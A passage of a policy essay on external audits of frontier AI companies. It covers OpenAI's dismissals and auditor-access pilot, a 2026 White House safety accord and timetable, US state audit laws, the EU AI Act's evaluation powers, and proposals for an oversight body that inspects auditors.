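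Wang's case had less to do with auditors. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting and, according to the letter, did not remove that access when asked. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public statements. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to describe what they did. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. The reason Korbak was given may also be true even if METR itself wasn't the problem, since someone can share information improperly with an authorised partner. But OpenAI hasn't said what Korbak shared or which rule the sharing broke, so other employees can't tell what to avoid.

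That uncertainty matters to auditors whichever side is right. An engineer who isn't sure whether a frank answer could get them fired will probably give a cautious one. The auditor might never learn that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, or realise that anything was left out. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors.

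OpenAI didn't end that work, and METR is one of the four organisations in the November pilot. The pilot's rules are clearer, but they are narrow. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

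OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about something they learned informally.

A list of employees approved to talk to auditors gives those people some protection, because nobody can reasonably punish them for doing so. It also lets the company choose whom the auditor interviews. An engineer who disagreed with a decision may be the person the auditor most needs to meet, but may not want the company to know they are willing to talk. A better rule would let auditors choose whom to interview and talk to them in private, and would forbid the company to punish anyone for an honest answer. The company could still limit what the auditors publish about trade secrets.

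*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal *safe harbours*, which would protect people who carry out safety research and audits in good faith and follow established practices. Employees who answer auditors' questions need protection too, since they have more to lose than the auditors.

Two of the dismissed researchers had previously worked for evaluators. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Moves like theirs can make an evaluator too friendly with a company that employs former colleagues, but they also give the company staff who understand what evaluators need. A drawback of cooling-off periods is that they delay this benefit.

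### An auditor by 31 December

Most of these arrangements exist because a company agreed to them, and governments have begun to ask for more. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord, which set no dates, as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

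*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) summarises a timetable the White House published in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

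The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, then receive the report years later. The auditor would also start before the company's standards for its controls were due, so it might have little to check the controls against. The board committee could hold its first meeting before the auditor had found anything.

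Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a large team with access to every internal model, another could hire a small firm to read its policies, and both would have an external auditor. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and so would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the criticism is easy to verify and seems correct.

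OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention the stronger promise of employee-like access that Sam Altman made in September. A vague public commitment can do harm if a company uses it to replace a more specific one.

The President also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could ask for the auditors' reports and question the companies about them. For now, a company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a promise but not the law.

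### Laws on outside audits

Several US states have gone further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws that three of them passed in 2026:

- Illinois requires developers of frontier AI models to have an independent third-party audit every year. Its law, SB 315, also has rules on the auditors' access, on how long to keep the results and on publishing them.
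- California passed two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups to develop standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

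Only the Illinois law requires an AI company to be audited. California is regulating the auditors first, and Virginia is deciding how to regulate them. Each approach has a drawback on its own. Illinois may require audits before anyone has agreed on what makes a good auditor, as New York City did for hiring software, while California may register auditors whom no company has to hire.

A ban on unregistered auditors also needs a narrow definition of an audit. Journalists and academics have found some of the most serious faults in algorithms without the owners' permission, and a broad ban could deter them.

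California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. It leaves companies to design their own ways of managing risk and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check what they say. *Trust but Verify* reports that this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argues that California will have to strengthen the organisations that do the checking.

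Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a stronger power under Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do this to assess compliance if the information from the provider isn't enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It may demand access to the model, including its source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

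The Commission may also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The company under examination doesn't choose them, which removes the main conflict of interest in the American arrangements. The experts must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This independence requirement will exclude many of the people who know leading models best. The Act also doesn't require such evaluations at regular intervals, so a company could go years without one.

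### Checking the auditors' work

Even a legally appointed auditor can do poor work, and the public may not find out until something goes wrong. The Transparency Coalition says that reputation keeps accounting firms honest, citing Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. Its collapse should make other auditors more careful, but the risk of collapse didn't make Arthur Andersen careful enough.

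Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Such a body could learn a lot from a sample. Suppose a firm has carried out 50 audits of loan models and five of them are seriously flawed. If inspectors choose ten of the 50 at random and can recognise a flawed audit, they have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Sampling would work less well for audits of the leading AI companies, because there are so few of these companies. The inspectors would have to review most of those audits, and would need nearly as much access and expertise as the auditors.

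The inspectors could also become too close to the industry. The US government already tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI isn't independent, because it works through voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" within government. An agency that needs a company's consent to test its next model has a reason not to offend the company, as does an auditor who depends on the company's fees.

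An auditor of auditors would therefore need its own legal right to see the evidence and funding that companies couldn't withdraw. It should also publish its inspections, as the accounting board does, so that people who can't judge an audit themselves can at least see how often an auditor's past work has failed inspection.
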